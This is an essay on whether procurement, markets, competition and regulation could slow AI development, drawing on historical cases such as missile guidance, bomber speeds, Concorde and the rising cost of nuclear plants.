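# Will markets and governments limit the pace of AI as they limited earlier technologies?

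## What would it mean for outside pressures to limit AI's pace?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems able to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software or reading a medical scan. A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable systems, called frontier models. The pace of AI is how quickly the capabilities of the best systems improve. It depends partly on how hard the technical problems are and partly on people outside the laboratories: customers, investors, rival firms and states, legislators, and members of the public who object to a product or to the data centre that runs it.

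People in these positions shaped many earlier technologies, from missiles and airliners to nuclear reactors. In some cases the technology stopped improving even though engineers knew how to take it further. Whether the same will happen to AI is hard to discuss because "slowing AI down" can mean at least four things.

### Four effects

Development slows when improvements arrive later than they otherwise would. Many Soviet factories, for example, kept making old models. *Introductory essay* (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999) describes how central planners set prices and rewarded managers for the quantity they produced in the current quarter. A manager who retooled for a new product risked lowering his current output for little later reward. A 1965 reform tied rewards more closely to profit, but innovation slowed further because the planners had left the price system unchanged. The most profitable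 products were therefore old ones whose production costs had fallen well below their official prices.

A cap is a level of capability at which development stops for a long time. Jet airliners reached a cruising speed of roughly 900 kilometres an hour around 1960, and passengers have flown no faster since, except on Concorde. A capped technology will be no more capable after another ten years, but a year or two of flat results looks the same whether a technology has reached a cap or is improving slowly.

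Redirection shifts development effort to a different path without reducing it. Household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than gas, and MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes this to the power industry's influence. The same technology can also be capped in one respect and redirected in another. Aircraft speeds levelled off, for example, but manufacturers kept cutting fuel consumption long afterward.

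Diffusion, the spread of an existing technology into use, can be slow while development is fast. The diffusion of the polygraph, or lie detector, was slow only in the courts. After a 1922 murder trial, a US federal court refused to admit evidence from methods that lacked general acceptance among scientists, and the polygraph failed that test. Yet by 1983, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology, Americans outside the federal government were taking more than a million polygraph tests a year for hiring purposes. Similarly, a hospital may take five years to adopt an AI system without delaying the next model, unless the lost sales leave the developer short of money to train it.

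### Four pressures

Each of the pressures that might produce these effects has, at one time or another, done the opposite.

Procurement is the state's purchase of goods and services, including the requirements it writes into contracts. It is most powerful under monopsony, where one buyer dominates the market, as a defence ministry does for missiles. Early solid-state electronic devices were worse than the older valves on most commercial criteria, and MacKenzie and Wajcman describe military support as crucial in sustaining them. But the armed forces preferred a different route to miniaturisation from the integrated circuit, which eventually won. So a large buyer can speed up a field without controlling where it goes. It can also stop paying, and once a ministry is satisfied with the accuracy of its missiles, the main reason to improve it is gone.

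Market demand and finance cover what private customers will pay and what investors expect them to pay later. Thomas Edison had to sell electric light at a price no higher than gas light, and the copper in his wires was a crucial cost. A lamp's electrical power equals the current squared times the resistance (P = I²R), so a filament with four times the resistance needs only half the current for the same power, and a smaller current needs less copper. The price target therefore determined the filament's resistance before Edison had found a material for it. Demand can also fail. The German chemical firm I. G. Farben moved from synthetic ammonia to wood alcohol and then to gasoline made from coal, taking the last step under a government that wanted independence from foreign raw materials in wartime. Du Pont, in the United States, also moved into ammonia and wood alcohol but did not go on to gasoline.

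Competition pushes firms and states to advance their technology because those that don't lose customers or wars. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that governments also do more to speed the adoption of new technology when they face stronger rivalry from other states, because they fear attack or coercion. But technologies also compete with one another, and a good substitute can hold back a new one. Established products have a further advantage because engineers keep improving what people already use. Typewriter makers adopted the QWERTY keyboard layout to stop keys from jamming, and it stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. Economists dispute how often such lock-in preserves something clearly inferior, and the evidence that other layouts are faster is ambiguous.

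Regulation and public opposition have a mixed record too, although they look like the pressures most certain to restrain a technology. In the mid-1970s, molecular biologists voluntarily halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then threatened a complete ban, held months of public hearings, and in February 1977 adopted rules stricter than the federal ones. Cambridge still became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Issues in Science and Technology attributes this to the trust that the hearings built. That may be right, but Harvard and MIT were already in Cambridge, so the safer conclusion is that strict rules did not prevent the industry's growth there.

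Secrecy held back civilian nuclear technology and arguably hastened military nuclear technology. From 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to hold back papers on fission. Soviet physicists noticed that such papers were missing from the leading American journal, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to build one. After the war, US law made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default and gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material, which shut private companies out of nuclear power until Congress loosened the rules in 1954.

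### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers first train it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. The developer then gives it tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing software, scores its attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Finally, staff test the model and decide whether to release it.

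All this takes training compute, the computation used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for the text-prediction stage is six arithmetic operations per parameter per fragment of text, so doubling both the size of the model and the amount of text multiplies the computation by four. Developers therefore need very large numbers of specialised chips, buildings and electricity to run them, and researchers who can get more out of each operation. Much of the money goes on capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, and investors must commit it years before they know what customers will pay.

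The pressures enter at different points:

- Customers and investors act on the money, and through it on everything else.
- Governments can restrict the sale of chips, require tests before a release, or attach conditions to their own contracts.
- Residents can oppose a data centre or a power line.
- Rivals bid up the price of researchers and chips, and they also give each developer a reason to hurry.

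A rule about releasing AI models affects diffusion first. It affects development only if it reduces the developer's revenue or if compliance takes staff time away from work on the next model. A shortage of chips affects development directly.

### A fixed order, or a chosen one?

How much such pressures can achieve depends on what drives technical change. Technological determinism here means the view that technologies arrive in a largely fixed order whatever people choose. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas suggested that the steamboat was inevitable once the boat and the steam engine existed. Their main evidence was that people often make the same invention independently. Kelly (2010) makes the stronger claim that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

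*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) applies the argument to AI. The three wrote it for Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and it ends with a recruitment notice, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones, in a branching "tech tree", and that once the prerequisites exist, someone soon takes the next step. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886 on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and the Aztecs built irrigation works, street grids and a tax bureaucracy independently of Spain. In their view, limits on nuclear power don't refute the argument, because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants do the same job at similar cost. They consider technologies without substitutes a fairer test, such as nuclear weapons, which many states built despite efforts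 to stop them. They conclude that a country that refused AI would fall behind, because AI could raise output in almost every occupation, and that systems that replace workers entirely will come whether or not any particular company builds them.

The argument made by Barnett and colleagues is weakest on timing. They claim only that governments cannot forgo a technology, and concede that governments may delay it or regulate its use. But a delay would itself limit AI's pace. Their Aztec example also allows for long delays. After some ten thousand years of separate development, the Aztecs had no iron tools and no wheeled transport, so societies can converge on similar inventions and still be millennia apart. Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but set it aside because only one generation has passed since it became feasible and any competitive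 advantage would take decades to show. That caution is reasonable for cloning, but it also means that no restraint seen so far could count against their thesis until it had lasted a very long time.

Their one piece of evidence from AI itself has a similar problem. They infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that the compute for a GPT-4-level model became available only around 2020, and they note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The short gap suggests that developers move quickly once they can. But so many chips existed because customers had been paying for them, and a determinist who starts the account in 2020 leaves out that earlier demand.

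The rival view, the social shaping of technology, is that institutions and interests select what engineers improve. MacKenzie and Wajcman answer the argument from simultaneous invention by arguing that supposedly identical inventions often differ in important ways. American and Soviet engineers both started from the German V-2 rocket but built significantly different missiles. Attitudes to labour also mattered. English manufacturers prized machines that saved labour, but admirers of the brocade loom in France in 1784 praised it for employing twice as many workers as the plain-cloth loom. When a technology does follow a steady path, called a technological trajectory, the path persists because people expect the improvement and invest in it.

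Social shaping does not imply that AI will develop slowly. MacKenzie and Wajcman themselves write that market competition makes technical change inevitable. They attribute this compulsion to society rather than to the machines, which implies that different rules or customers would produce a different compulsion. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, go further and report that scholars of technology have conclusively rejected determinism. That seems too strong for the version of determinism in which competition drives technical change, because its supporters and social shaping scholars would expect much the same thing over long periods.

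Determinists and adherents of social shaping disagree mostly about AI's next few decades. Determinists expect similar capabilities to appear on a similar schedule whichever company or country leads, and they expect a ban in one place to move the work to another. Adherents of social shaping expect AI to progress fastest in whatever people with money or authority ask for, and to change direction and pace when those people change their minds. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that societies can deliberately advance some technologies ahead of others, and cites renewable energy as an example. Kulveit adds in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity's present weakness at coordination need not be permanent.

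Beliefs about whether AI can be slowed also affect its pace. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. Warnings about a rival can also speed up a technology. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter about a possible German atomic bomb, which helped to start the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one first. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recounts that Germany never mounted a sustained effort.

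### What we would observe

Economists say that a constraint binds if loosening it would change the outcome. A motorway speed limit does not bind a tractor, for example, because the tractor cannot go that fast. Similarly, an outside pressure limits AI's pace if the best systems would improve faster when it eased.

A slowdown in AI would not by itself show that outside pressures were limiting it, because progress may also falter for internal reasons. Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures by comparing the growth of bottlenecks (B) with the growth of innovations that overcome them (I). If B > I, technology stagnates; if B = I, it advances steadily; if B < I, each advance makes the next one easier and progress accelerates. Any of these could happen without pressure from regulators or customers. They also cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research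 productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort must double every 13 years to keep the pace constant, so a purely technical difficulty creates a need for more money, and investors decide how long to provide it.

A flattening curve is also an unreliable sign of a cap. In the early 2000s, the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to internet adoption and expected the share of users to settle at about 72%. That share has since passed 90% in the United States.

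Better evidence would come from how pressures affect developers' decisions. If the pressures were binding, developers would postpone or shrink training runs that they had the technical means to carry out, and would cite lost contracts, failed fundraising, legal duties or local opposition. Progress on measures of what the best systems can do would fall behind its earlier trend, then recover when the pressure lifted. If the pressures redirected development instead, spending would hold up, but developers would work on cheaper or more specialised models rather than more capable ones. A cap would require much more. Every leading developer, in every country able to compete, would have to stay near the same level for years despite having chips and researchers to spare.

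If outside pressures were not limiting AI's pace, rules would change where and when companies release their models, but capabilities would continue on their earlier trend. Private customers would replace a government that cancelled its contract, and new investors would replace nervous ones. One company could pause for a few weeks whether or not the pressures were limiting the overall pace. The useful evidence is whether that company later returns to its old schedule and whether its rivals waited or pulled ahead.

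## How did military buyers speed up, redirect and end the improvement of weapons?

Between 1962 and 1986, the typical miss distance of a new American land-based missile fell from about two kilometres to roughly a hundred metres. Over the same period, nuclear bombs stopped getting bigger and bombers stopped getting faster, although engineers knew how to continue both trends. The US government bought all the American weapons, so their history shows how a dominant buyer can affect the pace of a technology.

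### Who wanted accurate missiles?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed guidance engineers, military officers and former defence secretaries for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance. He argues that laboratories, firms and rival armed services created the demand for accuracy while they were building the instruments. In his account, accuracy was not a natural result of technical progress, and political leaders did not choose a strategy and then order missiles to suit it.

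An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fires its main rocket for only three to five minutes. A smaller rocket makes the final adjustments, and the warheads then coast for most of the half-hour flight. The guidance system therefore has to get the speed and direction almost exactly right near the start. In an inertial system, gyroscopes sense rotation, accelerometers sense changes in speed, and a computer works out the missile's position from their readings. An enemy cannot jam an inertial system because it needs no outside signals.

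In the late 1940s it was not clear that this could work. The physicist George Gamow, who sat on an Air Force advisory panel, thought it fundamentally impossible because accelerometers cannot detect gravity. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) gives the example of a falling lift, where an accelerometer would read zero as the lift sped towards the ground. Designers get round the problem by storing a mathematical model of the Earth's gravity in the missile's computer.

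Charles Stark Draper, who ran the Instrumentation Laboratory at MIT, won the argument before he had a finished system. Koch and Chanoch (2011), in a paper also titled *Inventing Accuracy*, recount that he arranged a classified conference and invited Gamow along with the groups that the Air Force was funding. Gamow did not come, and the military took his absence as a concession and kept funding the work.

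Draper also set up a graduate programme at MIT, which produced influential members of what MacKenzie calls the "guidance mafia", an informal network of Air Force officers and specialists committed to inertial guidance. The main rival to inertial guidance in the 1950s was radio guidance, in which ground stations track the missile and send it corrections. Radio was more accurate but easier to disrupt. Supporters of inertial guidance argued that accuracy hardly mattered because the war plan called for a single massive blow, and the Air Force dropped radio. Inertial guidance later made missiles precise, but the Air Force, its main customer, did not much care about precision when it made that choice.

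The Navy had even less use for accuracy. Its first submarine-launched missile, Polaris, was meant to survive a Soviet attack and then destroy cities, so a miss of a few hundred metres made little difference. The Special Projects Office, which ran the programme, cared more about reliability and delivery on schedule. Polaris was also a problem for the Air Force. According to *Minuteman missile*, an encyclopaedia article, planners reasoned that if missiles only had to threaten the Soviet population, Polaris would do the job far better than the Air Force's Minuteman.

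The Air Force needed a different job for its land-based missiles. One that submarines could not yet do was destroying Soviet missiles in their underground silos, which strategists call counterforce targeting. This gave the Air Force a reason to buy greater accuracy and Draper's laboratory a reason to promise it. MacKenzie writes in the book, as quoted by Downes in *Response 9*, that the usual daily concern was "not Armageddon, or even the Russians" but contracts, budgets, reputations and keeping rivals off one's turf.

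The Navy eventually followed, after a long internal fight. A submarine cannot measure its own position and speed perfectly, but a missile can correct for the error by sighting a star in flight. The Special Projects Office resisted star sightings on the Poseidon missile because they added complexity and could turn a weapon for retaliation into one for attacking silos. Great Circle, a group of Navy planners, wanted a missile that could attack silos. The office accepted star sightings for the next missile, Trident C4, mainly to support a longer range, which gave submarines more ocean to hide in. Meanwhile, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger was pressing for limited nuclear options, which required accuracy. The next missile, Trident D5, could destroy hardened silos.

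Airlines and the buyers of most military aircraft redirected inertial navigation toward low cost, small size and reliability. An error that grew by about one nautical mile per hour of flight was good enough for them. Their suppliers turned to laser gyroscopes, which detect rotation with light instead of a spinning wheel. France and China built nuclear missiles but did not pursue accuracy as the United States did, because their forces were too small for an attack on Soviet or American silos to make sense.

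### What was accuracy worth?

Engineers measure missile accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. In a *National Intelligence Estimate* that the State Department later published, American analysts expected the CEP of Soviet ICBMs to fall to about 3.7 kilometres by 1963 and to perhaps half that between 1965 and 1970. In 1983, Bunn and Tsipis cited an estimate of 250 metres for the Soviet SS-19.

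The table gives approximate published estimates for American missiles, whose exact accuracy was secret. The last column is a calculation from the other figures.

| Missile | In service | Yield per warhead (megatons) | CEP (km) | Lethality per warhead (Minuteman I = 1) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minuteman I | 1962 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Minuteman II | 1965 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 20 |
| Minuteman III, upgraded | 1979 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 40 |
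| MX | 1986 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 150 |

Yield is the energy of the explosion, and one megaton equals a million tonnes of TNT. Lethality here means destructive power against a hardened target such as a silo. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, gives the standard formula:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

A blast spreads in three dimensions, so the distance at which it can crush a silo grows with the cube root of the yield, Y. The area within that distance grows with Y^(2/3). The warheads scatter over an area proportional to CEP². K therefore measures the area the blast destroys relative to the area over which the warheads scatter.

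Halving the CEP multiplies K by four. Getting the same gain from a bigger bomb takes eight times the yield, because K is proportional to Y^(2/3) and 4^(3/2) = 8. (Leitenberg mistakenly gives eight as the increase in K.) The MX warhead had less than a third of the yield of the first Minuteman's warhead and was about 150 times as lethal against a silo.

The chance of destroying a silo cannot exceed 100%, however high K rises. If warheads scatter evenly around the target, the chance that one of them destroys it is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²), where R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. Bunn and Tsipis put R at about 300 metres for a half-megaton warhead and an American silo. With the SS-19's CEP of 250 metres, the formula gives 63%, which matches their figure. Halving the CEP raises the chance to 98%, as would an eightfold increase in yield. Halving the CEP again would add less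 than two percentage points.

By then other weaknesses matter more. Bunn and Tsipis considered 75% a plausible reliability for Soviet missiles, and better guidance does not help a missile that fails on launch. They also doubted that either side knew its own accuracy well. A new American ICBM typically had 25 to 30 test flights at first and five to ten a year afterwards, since one missile often cost more than $10 million. Errors shared by a whole group of missiles, such as a wrong estimate of gravity or winds along their route, might show up only in a real attack.

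So for a given silo, some level of accuracy is enough for a buyer, but the opponent can raise that level by strengthening the silo. Leitenberg gives a Minuteman warhead a 96.8% chance of destroying a silo built to withstand a pressure of 300 pounds per square inch, a 59% chance at 2,000 pounds and a 26% chance at 10,000. When the Soviet Union strengthened its silos, it gave the Air Force a new reason to pay for better guidance.

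Improvements slowed with the MX. MacKenzie regards its guidance unit as the culmination, and possibly the end, of Draper's approach. Northrop struggled to manufacture the unit. The government could not decide where to base the missile, and in 1985 Congress limited deployment to 50, half the number President Reagan had requested. The end of the Cold War then removed much of the reason to attack silos.

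### Why call a trajectory a self-fulfilling prophecy?

A technology keeps improving along a steady line only while people continue to believe and invest in it, so a forecast of improvement can help bring the improvement about. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) objects to economists' term for such lines, "natural trajectories", because it suggests a thrown stone, which needs a person only at the start and then follows the laws of physics.

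Missile accuracy shows how this affects opponents as well as supporters. Some people feared that accurate missiles would tempt one side to strike first in a crisis, but many of them did not fight the improvements because they thought accuracy was bound to increase and that no arms control agreement could stop it. MacKenzie argues that their silence helped make the increase possible.

MacKenzie's study of supercomputers shows the same process in engineering decisions. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed that the fastest machines would become ten times faster every five years. The designer of one machine, the ETA10, therefore aimed for ten times the speed of its predecessor. An expert told him that better chips would provide four times the speed, so he planned to get the remaining factor of 2.5 by running several processors at once. The expected rate also held designers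 back, since a more ambitious machine would have carried more technical risk and cost more, and few customers paid over $20 million. MacKenzie sees a similar mixture of belief and investment in the growth of integrated circuits.

He does not claim that every prophecy comes true, and some fail because the physics is too hard or the money runs out. The effect of belief is also hard to separate from that of demand. As the lethality formula shows, an officer who wanted to destroy silos had good reason to buy accuracy whether or not he thought it inevitable. The contrast with airlines is stronger evidence for the influence of customers than for that of prophecy, because engineers working with the same basic instruments improved different things to meet their buyers' demands.

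### Why did bombs stop growing?

On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. The largest American test, in 1954, had reached 15 megatons. No country has tested a larger bomb since 1961, although Soviet engineers had designed theirs for about 100 megatons and halved the yield to reduce fallout.

Part of the reason was that the bomb weighed around 27 tonnes and did not fit inside the aircraft that carried it. It was also wasteful. The area a bomb flattens grows with its yield to the power of 2/3, so a 50-megaton bomb flattens only about 14 times as much area as a one-megaton bomb, while fifty separate one-megaton bombs could flatten 50 times as much.

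To destroy missile silos, the military relied on greater accuracy rather than higher yield. Halving a warhead's typical miss distance (its CEP) is worth as much as an eightfold increase in yield, and guidance engineers halved it several times. From the late 1960s, designers also put several warheads on one missile and aimed each at a different target. Smaller warheads made this possible, because a missile can lift only a limited weight. Davis (1973) described the resulting prospect of a first strike that could destroy 95% of either superpower's land-based missiles.

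The Soviet Union did keep warheads of roughly 20 megatons on some of its heaviest missiles. That fits the same explanation, since its early missiles were less accurate and needed more yield to compensate.

In a 1963 treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty probably also helped to keep the 1961 record in place, because a 50-megaton test underground was hardly practical. But it cannot explain why the United States replaced one-megaton missile warheads with warheads a third as powerful, since it had already tested the larger ones and was free to go on building them.

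### How do rising prices shrink orders?

Bombs reached a size beyond which more yield was of little use, but budgets have more often been the limit for combat aircraft and warships. In the early 1980s the aerospace executive Norman Augustine plotted the price of American tactical aircraft against the year each entered service. He found that the price of one aircraft rose about fourfold every ten years, or around 15% a year, much faster than the defence budget. He joked that if both trends continued, the entire budget would buy a single aircraft in 2054.

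Simple accounting partly explains the trend described by Augustine's law. A new aircraft has a large development cost that does not depend on how many the buyer orders. If D is that cost, N the number ordered and v the cost of producing one more, the average cost of an aircraft is D/N + v. When a ministry cuts its order to save money, D/N rises, so the aircraft looks even more expensive and legislators have an argument for cutting again.

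The F-22, a stealth fighter designed to defeat Soviet aircraft, shows the effect. The US Air Force originally planned to buy 750 and received 187 for operational use. Suppose development costs $30 billion and each additional aircraft costs $140 million, which is roughly the scale of the F-22's costs. The average cost is $180 million per aircraft if the Air Force buys 750, but $300 million if it buys 187, because the same development cost is spread over fewer aircraft.

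The F-22 was cut because of falling need as well as price. The Soviet Union collapsed before the fighter entered service, and it had little use in the wars of the 2000s in Iraq and Afghanistan. Defence Secretary Robert Gates ended production in favour of the F-35, a newer fighter. Foreign orders might have kept production going, but Congress had forbidden exports to protect the F-22's secrets. The F-35 has many foreign customers, and its makers have delivered more than a thousand. Augustine's trend is therefore weaker where several governments share the cost.

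The US Navy planned to build 32 Zumwalt stealth destroyers but built only three. Each had two large guns designed to fire guided shells at targets on land. Because three ships needed far fewer shells than 32, the estimated price rose to around $800,000 a shell, and the Navy stopped buying them, leaving the guns without ammunition. The Navy went back to building an older class of destroyer, the Arleigh Burke, and later began to replace the Zumwalt's guns with launchers for hypersonic missiles.

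### Why did bombers stop getting faster?

A rival weapon can remove a requirement. In the 1950s the US Air Force ordered the B-70, a bomber designed to cross the Soviet Union at three times the speed of sound and an altitude above 20 kilometres. Flying higher and faster was then the accepted way to escape defending fighters.

Better Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and the ICBM undermined the plan. In May 1960 one of these anti-aircraft missiles brought down an American U-2 spy plane flying at a similar height. The ICBM could reach the same targets in half an hour, and the Soviet Union had no defence against it. Koch and Chanoch link the fall in funding for new bombers to reports of a large Soviet lead in missiles, reports that later proved greatly exaggerated.

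In 1961 President Kennedy reduced the B-70 bomber to a research programme. Air Force generals objected, and Congress voted more money than the administration wanted, but Defence Secretary Robert McNamara declined to spend the extra. The manufacturer completed two aircraft, which flew at three times the speed of sound, so the bomber was technically feasible. No American bomber that has entered service since has flown as fast, and the B-2, which entered service in the 1990s, flies slower than sound.

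The missiles that displaced the B-70 were inaccurate by later standards, but they were accurate enough to hit cities and airfields, so they took over the bomber's most important job.

### When can a buyer cap a technology?

These cases suggest four conditions under which a buyer limits how far a product improves. The product has only one serious buyer, which judges it by a narrow measure such as yield or speed. Engineers can meet that buyer's requirement, after which further improvement is worth little. Each better version also costs more than the last.

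A defence ministry has more power to stop a technology's improvement when no one else is buying it. Airlines paid for their own line of gyroscopes, so no ministry could have stopped work on inertial navigation by losing interest in it. The export ban on the F-22, by contrast, left the aircraft's future to one air force and the politicians who funded it. But even a single government can act like several buyers. The rivalry between the Air Force and the Navy gave both of them reasons to buy accurate missiles that a lone service might not have had.

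Whether a weapon continues to meet a military requirement depends on what other people do. The Navy's original need for accuracy was easy to satisfy because its targets were cities, which do not become harder to destroy as warheads become more accurate. But the Soviet Union could strengthen its missile silos, so destroying them could require more accuracy. The ICBM reduced the need for the B-70 bomber by doing the same job at lower risk.

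Rising cost seems less essential than the other factors. Bombs stopped growing mainly because they were heavy and extra yield was of little use, even though a large bomb is a cheap source of explosive power. High prices mattered more for the F-22 and the Zumwalt, where the government gave up capabilities it still wanted and would have accepted at a lower price.

A serious objection to calling any of these outcomes a cap is that American weapons kept getting better at destroying targets, and much of the effort moved elsewhere. Yield stopped rising, but missiles became more lethal. Bombers stopped getting faster, but designers made them harder to detect on radar and armed them with cruise missiles, which could fly the last and most dangerous part of the route. The F-22's production line closed while work on the F-35 continued. Governments have sometimes abandoned a whole class of weapon, as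 many did with biological weapons, but they did not abandon nuclear missiles or combat aircraft because a requirement had been met or the price was high.

The objection is largely right about weapons as a whole but less convincing about particular technologies. A forecast made in 1960 by extending the trend in bomber speeds would have been wrong for more than sixty years. A buyer's cap is therefore easier to predict for a specific measure than for general usefulness. A ministry satisfied with how well an AI system transcribes intercepted speech may stop paying for better transcription, but that would do little to slow AI as a whole if that ministry or anyone else still wanted systems better at writing software.

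## What held back civilian technologies and banned weapons: customers, costs or rules?

A defence ministry could stop a weapon from being improved by losing interest in it, because it was the only buyer. Civilian technologies usually have many possible buyers, and their makers also have to satisfy lenders, regulators and neighbours. When such a technology stalls, several pressures are usually responsible, and people tend to credit the one they already favoured. Researchers can sometimes separate the causes by finding a time or place where one of them was missing.

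### Did the ban on sonic booms end supersonic travel?

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound. Sixteen airlines took options on more than 70 aircraft, but only the two national airlines, British Airways and Air France, bought any. They flew 14 between them from 1976 to 2003.

Concorde was expensive to develop and to run. It carried about 100 passengers, while the Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970, carried more than three times as many and burned roughly a third as much fuel per passenger. Oil prices then quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. An early estimate put Concorde's development at about £150 million, but it cost more than £1 billion. Spread over 14 aircraft, that is over £70 million each, before the cost of building them. The British and French governments absorbed the loss. British Airways later made an operating profit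 on Concorde, mainly between London and New York, but an airline that had to cover the development cost could hardly have done so.

The United States had its own supersonic airliner programme, and the government paid most of the cost of Boeing's prototypes. Environmental groups campaigned against the noise and possible damage to the ozone layer, and economists who disagreed as widely as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson opposed the subsidy. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, with the Senate voting 51 to 46, and Boeing did not continue with its own money.

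In April 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land. People all along a supersonic aircraft's route hear its shock waves as a boom. In 1964 the FAA had tested public tolerance by subjecting Oklahoma City to more than 1,200 booms in six months. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

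The ban cannot explain the end of the American programme, which had lost its funding two years earlier. Pan Am and TWA, the American airlines whose orders Concorde most needed, gave up their options in January 1973, three months before the ban took effect. But the FAA had proposed the rule in 1970, so the airlines may have acted because they expected it.

The Atlantic provides better evidence, because the rule left ocean routes open and still no airline bought Concorde to fly them without state help. New York's airport authority kept Concorde out until 1977, but orders did not revive after it let the aircraft in. The Soviet Union had no comparable ban, and its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, carried passengers over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata. It made only 55 passenger flights before the state airline withdrew it in 1978. The Tu-144 was unreliable, so its failure is weak evidence about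 demand, but it shows that permission to fly over land was not enough to keep a supersonic airliner in service.

Concorde was therefore held back mainly by its cost relative to what passengers would pay. The rule probably mattered more for possible successors. It closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles, so any manufacturer would have sold fewer aircraft over which to spread its development costs. It also limited speed rather than noise, so a company that designed a quieter supersonic aircraft would have gained no new routes.

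In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground, by flying at a height and speed at which the atmosphere bends the shock waves back upward. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and set a noise standard instead. Boom already had about 130 orders and options for its planned airliner while the ban was in force, mostly for ocean routes. It still needs several billion dollars to develop the aircraft, and in December 2025 it announced it would sell gas turbines to data centres to help pay for it. If the ban was the main obstacle, investors should become much more willing to provide that money.

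### Why did American nuclear plants become so expensive?

American nuclear plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Those begun ten years later cost nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Construction accounts for 60–80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so this increase was enough to make new plants uncompetitive.

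American nuclear plants became more expensive as more were built, although engineers usually expect costs to fall. If the cost of a plant is proportional to x^(−b), where x is the total capacity built so far, each doubling of x reduces the cost by a share of 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. The assumed learning rate in official guidelines for new reactors is a few per cent. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, calculated a rate of −115% from 107 American plants, which means that each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost by 2.15. Costs also rose within each of the four main standard designs, so the mixture of designs was not hiding an improvement. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

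To find out why costs rose, Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one common type of nuclear plant into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, while the reactor design stayed the same, 72% of the increase came from the indirect costs of organising the work, such as engineering services, site supervision and temporary buildings.

Researchers could trace causes in more detail only for the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site, and another 30% to research and design changes. The remaining 40% or so came from performance falling for other reasons, such as low morale and missing tools. In a survey from the period, craft workers were unproductive for about 75% of their scheduled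 hours.

The Institute for Progress presents the 30% figure as the share of plant costs caused by regulation, but it concerns a single building whose direct costs made up only 3–4% of the total. The figure also leaves out some effects of regulation, because Eash-Gates and colleagues counted the paperwork required by new quality standards partly as research and design. The largest design change is hard to attribute either to regulation or to research and design. Westinghouse made the steel shell five times as thick so that its new reactor could cool itself without operators, which was a safety measure but also the company's own choice.

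Other evidence suggests a larger role for regulation. The number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to plants already under construction, so contractors had to remove finished work, redesign nearby systems and wait for approval. The Institute for Progress cites a 1980 study's estimate that regulation increased costs by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

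Ted Nordhaus, in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, disputes accounts that give regulation a minor part in the rising cost of nuclear plants. He argues that costs jumped twice, each time after a major change in the rules. In 1971 a court ruled that the regulator had to review the plants' environmental effects properly, and licensing stopped for about two years. Reactors completed under the new rules cost about 25% more and took over two years longer. The second jump followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. Reactors under construction at the time and later finished had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones.

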